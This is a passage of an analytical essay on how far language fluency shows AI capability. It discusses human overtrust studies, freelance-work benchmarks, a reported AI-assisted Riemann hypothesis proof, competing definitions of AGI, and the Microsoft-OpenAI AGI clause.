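Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that were hard for the models, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect better. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, because participants saw long and short explanations for the same set of questions.

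In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi uses the word "epistemia" for the general problem of readers treating plausible language as a substitute for truth. The experiments support his account of how readers behave. He also says that a model can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with patterns in language. Whatever the mechanism, GPT-3.5's internal probabilities were a better guide to which of its answers were reliable than the judgments of people reading them.

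Some people trust a model over their own correct judgement. *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) reports that participants often assumed an AI's wrong answers were right. When they disagreed with the AI, they sometimes doubted themselves or made up reasons why it might be correct.

### Guessing what else a model can do

A user who has seen a model answer one question has to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 such guesses. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

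For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. For example, they did not treat knowledge of a television comedy as evidence of skill at arithmetic. They were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one, especially when the model had failed at something easy. These are sensible rules for judging a person, and the mistakes come from applying them to a machine with a different pattern of strengths.

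Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If that user's questions are split equally among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, the model will be right only 67% of the time. The second model is more capable, but it makes more mistakes because its user trusts it too much.

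To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how people would revise their estimates. They then compared the predicted estimates with the actual answers of eight LLMs, using this score:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. α measures how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to reject a right one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, α is 1. If α is 99, a person should use the model only when at least 99% sure its answer is right.

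When α was 1, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with an average score of 0.57, rescaled from 0 to 1. When α was 99, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. This is modest evidence that a more capable model can be riskier when its user judges it by a few good answers, because the difference is small, the models are old, and the calculation used simulated people.

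Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after a series of swaps in a football match. People who saw this became more confident that the model would correctly answer an almost identical question about Alice's position, but it got that one wrong. A person who could answer one question would almost certainly be able to answer the other.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that participants assumed an AI would choose as they did, almost as strongly as they assumed it of other people. But their predictions were much less accurate for AI than for people.

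### What people believe about language models

Opinion surveys are less direct evidence, since respondents may be judging from news reports or a few chats. Experts know more about how the systems work, but their answers also depend on how questions are worded. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people, mostly researchers who work on language and computing. They found that 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI.

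In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are compatible, because something can be a significant step without being enough. Both surveys are old for a fast-moving field. The first predates ChatGPT's release, and "current approaches" now include far more reinforcement learning than they did at the time of the second.

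In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as having a point of view, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure or pain. The median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had it was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public.

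Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI would need subjective experience to do various jobs at a human level. Most of the public thought it would to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think subjective experience was necessary for any of the listed abilities. Someone who shares the public's view and doubts that machines feel anything could underestimate a system that already does such work well.

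## What fluent systems have achieved in work and research

Finished work, such as a proof or an animation made for a client, shows what a system can do more directly than conversation does, because good writing does little to hide an invalid proof or an animation the client rejects. Such results can also be used to check two opposite forecasts about language models. One is that a system that learns from words will stay shallow however well it writes, and the other is that a system that writes like an expert can do an expert's work.

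### The case that words are not enough

In 2022, after Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun set out the sceptical forecast in *AI and the limits of language*. Browning works on the philosophy of AI, and LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

People know many things they cannot put into words. Language works well for naming objects and stating how they are related, but poorly for conveying an irregular shape or the movements needed to surf a wave. Readers also rely on experience to fill in what a sentence leaves out, such as whether "the box was in the pen" refers to a playpen. A model trained only on text has no such experience.

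Browning and LeCun accepted that predicting text teaches a model something, since it has to learn to explain jokes and solve word problems. But they compared the model to a student who picked up the jargon without understanding the subject. They said a language model could explain how to do long division without being able to do it. They concluded that no amount of training on language alone would bring a system close to human intelligence.

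Benjamin Riley's essay *Large language mistake* (The Verge, November 2025) reached a similar conclusion from the brain research that Fedorenko and colleagues had summarised. People can still think after losing language, but an LLM has nothing left without it. Riley argued that if human thinking is largely independent of language, there is little reason to expect ever better models of language to match human intelligence.

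Riley also drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to argue that great scientific advances come from people who are dissatisfied with existing ideas. He saw no apparent reason for a model to be dissatisfied with its training data, so he expected it to remain a "dead-metaphor machine" that only recombines what people already know. In *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, Landymore reported a similar forecast by David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, who used a mathematical formula to argue that LLMs, as currently designed, could not be more creative than an average person.

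The weakest step in Riley's argument is the one from brains to machines. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to the essay, points out that text can contain much information about reasoning even if language and reasoning use separate brain networks. People write down their arguments, and a model can learn from them. The reply also notes that a brain without neural activity has nothing left either, so the comparison with aphasia proves little. In a later post, Riley makes the better argument that some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, never gets written down.

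### Two results in mathematics

The sceptical forecast still looked reasonable in early 2026. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI was producing some publishable results but no single "world-beating breakthrough".

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions made from polynomials, such as the one that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For this function, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial function reverses the function by turning (u, v) back into (u − v², v).

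The conjecture was that a polynomial function can always be reversed in this way if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The AI found a counterexample. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* explains that the counterexample was quick to check but difficult to find among a large number of possibilities.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

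ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. Under the hypothesis, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below x grows only slightly faster than √x.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, Lean's users certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four reasons:

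1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic staff and Claude produced within days.

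The quality of the writing did not affect any of these checks. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, so a judge who preferred the more readable proof would have chosen the wrong one.

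De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, which this one does not yet do. Their objection matters to the question of what mathematics is for, but the system still settled a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for over 160 years.

These results refute Cropley's limit, at least for mathematics, and Riley's claim that an AI system could only recycle existing knowledge. Riley's narrower claim about revolutions in scientific thinking is harder to test. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, which predates the Riemann proof, divides AI's advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Neither is a revolution in Kuhn's sense, but most human research isn't either. *The Larger Language Mistake* notes that even Einstein built on earlier work by Maxwell, Lorentz and Poincaré.

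### How much the tools and the mathematician contributed

The sceptics' best reply is that text prediction alone did not produce these results. Browning and LeCun were writing about systems trained only on language, but developers now add reinforcement learning (RL) and give models tools such as proof checkers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for 30 years that neural networks need to work with programs that follow explicit rules, and in May 2026 he called this trend an "absolute vindication".

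A proof checker can make a search much easier. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a model can suggest ten options for each, one of which is right. A model that can test only complete proofs may have to try 10^100 combinations, while one that can test each step separately needs at most 1,000 tries. Real checkers help less, because they confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. The model also has to suggest the right step. In the case of the Jacobian counterexample, the AI seems to have divided the work similarly, combining an intuition learned in training with an extensive computer search.

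Reinforcement learning is a more plausible candidate for what text prediction lacked. But Browning and LeCun thought models lacked experience of the physical world, which people get by watching, exploring and experimenting. Reinforcement learning instead gave models practice on problems with checkable answers, many of them written. Recent models have also learned from images, but these are unlikely to have contributed much to a proof in number theory. The sceptics were therefore right that models needed more than text prediction, but apparently wrong about what mathematics required.

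Human help is another part of the explanation. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

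Levent Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Other results needed much less guidance. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

Researchers still disagree about whether to build explicit rules into AI. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". Someone assessing a system's capability does not need to settle this disagreement, only to find out what the system can do with the tools its users will give it.

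Models already wrote well before developers added most of this RL and tool use, so the sceptics' reply weakens fluency as evidence more than it shows that LLM-based systems are limited.

### Paid freelance projects

Success in mathematics might not carry over to other work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Much paid work is only partly testable, since clients can judge it but no program can verify it.

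Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how much freelance work AI agents can do. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, any files needed, and the finished work that a paid professional delivered. The professionals took about 29 hours per project on average.

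An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the automation rate:

automation rate = projects in which the AI's work is at least as good ÷ all projects

An agent gets no credit for work that is nearly good enough. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about 6 projects out of 240. The underlying models could have described any of the deliverables in excellent English, but common failures included corrupted files, missing parts and crude visual work.

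*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had therefore risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The leading models wrote fluent English throughout that period, so fluency could not have tracked the change. Nor could a client in November 2026 have judged from fluency that Fable 5.2 would complete about twice as many projects as the other two.

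The index leaves out jobs that depend on talking with a client, such as tutoring. Language ability may matter more in those jobs, so it could still help predict performance in some paid work. But the results show that a system can write as well as a professional long before it can do most of the professional's work.

### Fluent errors about voting

Chatbots can also get much simpler questions wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

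If errors were independent, a voter who asked three questions would have a 36% chance of getting at least one bad answer at the average error rate, and a 70% chance at an error rate of one in three. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

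These errors are not good evidence that the chatbots reason badly, because voting rules change and differ between places, so a reliable answer depends more on finding current information than on intelligence. But a chatbot can state an outdated deadline as clearly as a current one, and a voter could not tell from the quality of the writing which chatbot was wrong three times as often as another.

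### Whether physical skill is the remaining gap

LeCun still argues that language makes machines look more capable than they are. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He has left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, and favours "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations develop.

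LeCun's main evidence is what machines still cannot do. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he accepts that LLMs can write code and pass the bar exam, but calls them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors. He says this is why there are still no household robots or level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could.

The lack of household robots is good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence of its cause, since robots also need affordable, safe and reliable hardware. The evidence from cars is mixed. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, but they operate only in certain areas, and Waymo had just paused freeway rides after several cars entered a construction closure. The cars also learn from driving data, so their success does not show that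 training on text is enough.

Text may teach a model more about the physical world than sceptics expected. In The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that LLMs have proven "far more grounded than critics expected", though she describes them as mimicking an understanding of physical experience. *The Larger Language Mistake* adds that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding a bicycle involves. That reader would probably still fall off at the first attempt, because knowing what riding involves does not make someone able to do it.

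Fluent systems also lack some skills that aren't physical. The *Remote Labor Index* contains only work that people deliver by computer, and Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost 59% of it. Some of those projects depend on judging images or three-dimensional designs, and even the best models remain less consistent at vision than at written reasoning.

### What fluency told an observer at each date

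In 2022, fluency showed that a model had learned a great deal about text, but not that it could carry out a procedure it explained. By October 2025, a system could write fluent English and still fail 39 out of 40 freelance projects. In November 2026, fluent systems could complete two in five and help prove the Riemann hypothesis. The systems' fluency had hardly changed, so someone who knew only that a new system wrote well could do little better than assume the success rate typical of systems at the time.

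Enthusiasts wrongly took good prose as evidence that a model could already do the work it described. Sceptics were right to reject that inference, but some then made the mistake of treating the models' origins in language as evidence of a permanent limit. Reading the models' output also did not show how soon they would pass that supposed limit. Mowshowitz notes that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof found with AI's help.

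## Definitions and declarations of AGI

By late 2026, AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but still failed at most of the freelance projects that researchers gave them. Whether such systems are AGI depends on which tasks count and how many of them a system must do well. Some definitions treat language as one ability among several, and others do not count it separately.

### The argument that AGI has arrived

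The claim that AGI exists is older than the current models. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared earlier language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but programmable for many purposes. On this view, later models would improve on the earlier ones, which were already general.

In February 2026, two philosophers, a linguist and a machine-learning researcher made a more detailed case in *Nature*. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do nearly every cognitive task that people can. They then require breadth, meaning ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They also require depth, meaning more than superficial ability in those domains. They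 set the required level with clear cases (a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not) and accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

Their argument, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

1. People credit one another with general intelligence without looking inside anyone's head. They infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.
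2. This is an inference to the best explanation: general intelligence explains what the other person does better than any alternative.
3. A fair observer should apply the same standard to machines.
4. Current LLMs have given more evidence of general intelligence than people normally ask of one another.
5. Current LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

An article by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes how Chen and colleagues grade the evidence in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of a Turing test. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models had reached the first two tiers.

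### Language without a body, a world or understanding

Critics often say that a system with only words lacks something intelligence requires. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had learned about the world with a healthy body before he fell ill. His case, like those of the patients with aphasia who could still reason, shows that an adult can keep an ability after losing something that may have helped develop it.

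The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, said the answer was inconsistent with the definition. If AGI must do almost everything people can do, and controlling a body is partly cognitive, then an alien that only talks might be intelligent without being AGI. Another commenter, Will Conner, said the usual reason for requiring a body is that a general intelligence has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. Both points imply that a system could write well and still be incapable of physical tasks.

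Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs know only words by saying that language is humanity's best tool for compressing knowledge about reality. The law provides a possible counterexample. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter said in the discussion at *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) that researchers had found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. His explanation was that models learn from written judgments, while judges also act on considerations they never write down. If he is right, training on more written judgments would not make LLMs decide cases like judges.

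Chen and colleagues define a world model modestly, as the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Anyone can test for this ability by asking a model what would happen if a glass fell on carpet instead of concrete. The definition does not answer Searle's claim that the man in the Chinese room could give correct answers and understand nothing, but it does not have to when the question is about capability. Even so, correct written answers are weak evidence that a system could guide a robot.

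Some critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine patterns from their training text, and infer that they must fail on truly new problems. By early 2026, however, models had already solved some new mathematical problems. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of a letter to *Nature*, that these results mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That explanation would not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove.

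Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare an LLM to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately, but only when asked. Conner objected that a general intelligence might need to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. For someone choosing a system, the importance of autonomy depends on the task. An oracle could be very good at diagnosing a patient who asks for help but useless at noticing that a patient on the ward has got worse.

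### Which replies concern capability

In a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objected to the second and third steps of the argument. He says Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two "black boxes" that an observer can compare by their outputs. He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence has no rival as an explanation of what people do. But engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of what LLMs do. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that this mechanism could not fully account for.

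That standard is too strict. Brain cells presumably account for everything people do, and a complete theory of them would not show that people lack intelligence. Token prediction also cannot explain why later models solve problems that GPT-2 could not, because GPT-2 predicted tokens too. In his longer Italian essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci rightly insists that complexity is different from mystery, but engineers who know the training objective still have to test a model to find out what it can do. In his letter, he names no task that LLMs will fail, so the letter is about when to use the word "intelligence".

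In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Edward Feser argues that defining intelligence by performance cannot separate it from a simulation of intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellow metal cannot separate it from pyrite. He compares AI to a stage magician, whose methods can only imitate magic. He grants that a model's mistakes sometimes expose the simulation, but says that fixing them only makes it more convincing. On that view, no performance could count as evidence of intelligence. The comparison fails for capability, because a proof that passes every check is a real proof even if the model that produced it only simulates intelligence.

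*Turing cycles*, a blog post, objects to the term "AGI" because people often use it to mean superintelligence, which is far more than Chen and colleagues claim. It also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, which would make the answer to their question yes in one sense and no in another.

Other critics challenge the evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour but says they must take account of everything else they know. In his example, a glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but a shopper who knew that many people had worked hard to make imitation fruit would have to look more closely. Maudlin's conclusion is about intelligence, and he adds that a lookup table could give the right answers without having any. But the example also applies to capability, because a sign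 that is reliable in people may be unreliable in machines trained to show it.

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities, makes a similar point more sharply in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He says it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of intelligence and then test it for those signs. He notes that he could brief someone on astrophysics without mastering it, and a listener who knew no astrophysics might be impressed. He makes an exception for computer code, which either runs or does not. The same reasoning applies to much of the second-tier evidence, such as mathematics, where a good result does not depend on how a reader feels about the prose. His other objection, that a machine can offer a lonely person words but not presence, is mostly about what people should use machines for.

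Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who make the most direct claims about capability, say that AGI originally meant robust ability in new and varied situations, and that high benchmark scores do not establish it. In one study they cite, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give firm ratings. They also cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate without key inputs but became unstable after small changes to the questions, which suggests that the models were relying on something other than the medical evidence. Newer models may do better, but anyone who claims that a model is general has to rule out these kinds of failure.

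### The argument without the Turing test

Feser says the evidence in the *Nature* article amounts to an appeal to the Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed one in 2025, but only when prompted to play a persona. Passing is weak evidence of general capability, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right to discount it.

Chen and colleagues' argument is almost as strong without it. Their second tier contains much stronger evidence and makes most of the first tier redundant, because a model that solves PhD-level problems written in English must be able to read English. People can also check the model's answers without mistaking it for a person.

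The weaker step is from the second tier to "almost all" cognitive tasks. People accept limited evidence of general intelligence in one another because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly count the coffee mugs in a photograph. Models that excelled at mathematics still miscounted, and a few months before the article appeared, the best AI agent failed at nearly all the projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. The same evidence can therefore support different conclusions about people and machines, even though using one standard for both sounds fair.

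There is still a good argument that LLMs had expert-level ability in a wide range of written tasks. That is enough for AGI if general intelligence means a much wider range of abilities than a calculator has, but it doesn't meet the definition Chen and colleagues started from, which requires AGI to do nearly everything a person can do with their mind. Later results have strengthened their case but have not shown that LLMs meet that definition.

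### A score with ten parts

Other researchers have tried to define AGI by measurement instead of by clear cases. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many mental tests vary together. Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

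| Ability (up to 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In the reading and writing category, recognising letters and words is worth 1 point, and reading comprehension, writing and English usage are worth 3 each. GPT-4 already had all 3 points for writing, so none of the 30-point gap between it and GPT-5 came from writing. Most of the gap came from reasoning, mathematics, hearing and vision.

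Other categories also include points for language. Tasks involving speech account for 8 of the 10 points for auditory processing, and the speed tests give 1 point each for reading and writing quickly. Together with the main category, that makes about 20 points. A text-only system that wrote perfectly and could do nothing else would get 7% of AGI: 3 points for writing, 3 for usage and 1 for writing speed. In practice, language affects the total score more than these weights show, because a system must be able to read the written questions used in many of the other tests to score on them.

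The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not show how close the models of late 2026 are. Further improvement in mathematics could not raise the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks there. Even a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics. Marks are capped because the test measures systems against a well-educated adult, so the score can understate what a system can do in its strongest field. The largest gap was in memory, since neither model could store new experiences and recall them days later.

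Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to form lasting memories. They recommend reporting all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, adds that they do not say whether performing when prompted is enough. Like the oracle example, this leaves open how much a system must do on its own initiative.

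*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes how the scores combine, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's thinking as a whole. It uses a generalised mean:

AGI_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so GPT-5 scores 57%. When p is 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49% and GPT-4 scores 15%. As p approaches 0, both scores fall to 0, because neither model earned any points for storing memories.

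The choice of p strongly affects how much language alone can contribute to the score. A system with full marks for reading and writing and none for anything else would score 10% when p is 1, but 1% when p is 0.5. No experiment can establish the right value for every purpose. A low value makes sense for someone who wants to hand over a whole job, because one missing ability can ruin the result. A high value makes sense for someone who can choose which tasks to give the system.

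### Economic work and a physics test

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Linguistic competence counts under this definition only to the extent that it helps a system do such work. The definition also requires autonomy, which Chen and colleagues consider unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their definition because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can make a lot of money. That objection is stronger against measuring AGI by revenue than against the Charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most kinds of valuable work.

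Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described his proposed test of scientific discovery in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. Developers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that a system that could do this would be AGI.

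Good prose doesn't count toward passing the test, and physicists could check the result. A correct theory should account for the small part of the shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory leaves unexplained, about 43 arcseconds per century. The cut-off date would make it hard to pass by copying, provided no later text leaked into the training data. But the system would have some help, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his first ideas about gravity and acceleration.

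Passing Hassabis's test would be strong evidence of scientific creativity, but failing it would be almost no evidence against human-level intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. A model might also fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from. In the *Nature* article's scheme, the test belongs in the third tier, which people do not have to reach. Hassabis also complained that current systems were inconsistent and sometimes failed at simple mathematics, but passing his test would not rule out that kind of unevenness.

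### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology could have depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft would lose those rights if OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner.

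The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle a dispute over whether the company had achieved AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test did not directly measure language or any other ability.

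Under new terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended the revenue-sharing agreement. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 and now covered models developed after AGI. The announcement did not define AGI, name the panel or specify what evidence its members would examine.

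These terms gave OpenAI a reason to favour an early declaration and Microsoft a reason to resist one, although Microsoft also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI and would have shared in its gains. On 27 February 2026, less than four weeks after the *Nature* article, the companies said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement. Under the new terms, which both companies published in a joint statement on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Fixed dates and a cap are much easier to enforce than a judgement about intelligence. The statement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the wording about technology progress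 that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

### What a panel would have needed

The evidence the panel needed would have depended on how the contract defined AGI. If the reported profit test still applied, the panel would mainly have needed financial accounts and credible profit forecasts. A popular chatbot with serious gaps in its abilities might have passed that test, and a more capable system might have failed it because it was expensive to run.

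Under the Charter's definition, the panel would have needed results from a representative sample of paid work, weighted by economic value. The system would have had to do the work with little human help, and judges would have had to compare its work with that of people in those jobs. The *Remote Labor Index* is the nearest existing model, but it covers only freelance projects delivered by computer, and a system can succeed on it by matching a professional, while the Charter requires better work. Because of sampling error, a system would need to succeed on more than about 56% of 240 randomly chosen projects for the panel to be confident, at the 95% level, that its true success rate was above half.

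Under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, the panel would have needed a separate result for each ability and would have had to agree beforehand how to treat a score of zero. Under any definition, it would have had to choose tasks that neither company had seen, run the tests itself and repeat them to check reliability. Panel members could have talked with the system to help them decide what to test. They could not have learned from this whether it would do most jobs better than people, and every recent OpenAI model would have conversed well.

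## Language in legal and company capability thresholds

The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models as those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published guidelines in July 2025 with a simpler test that uses the ability to generate language as an indicator of generality.

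### The European test for general-purpose models

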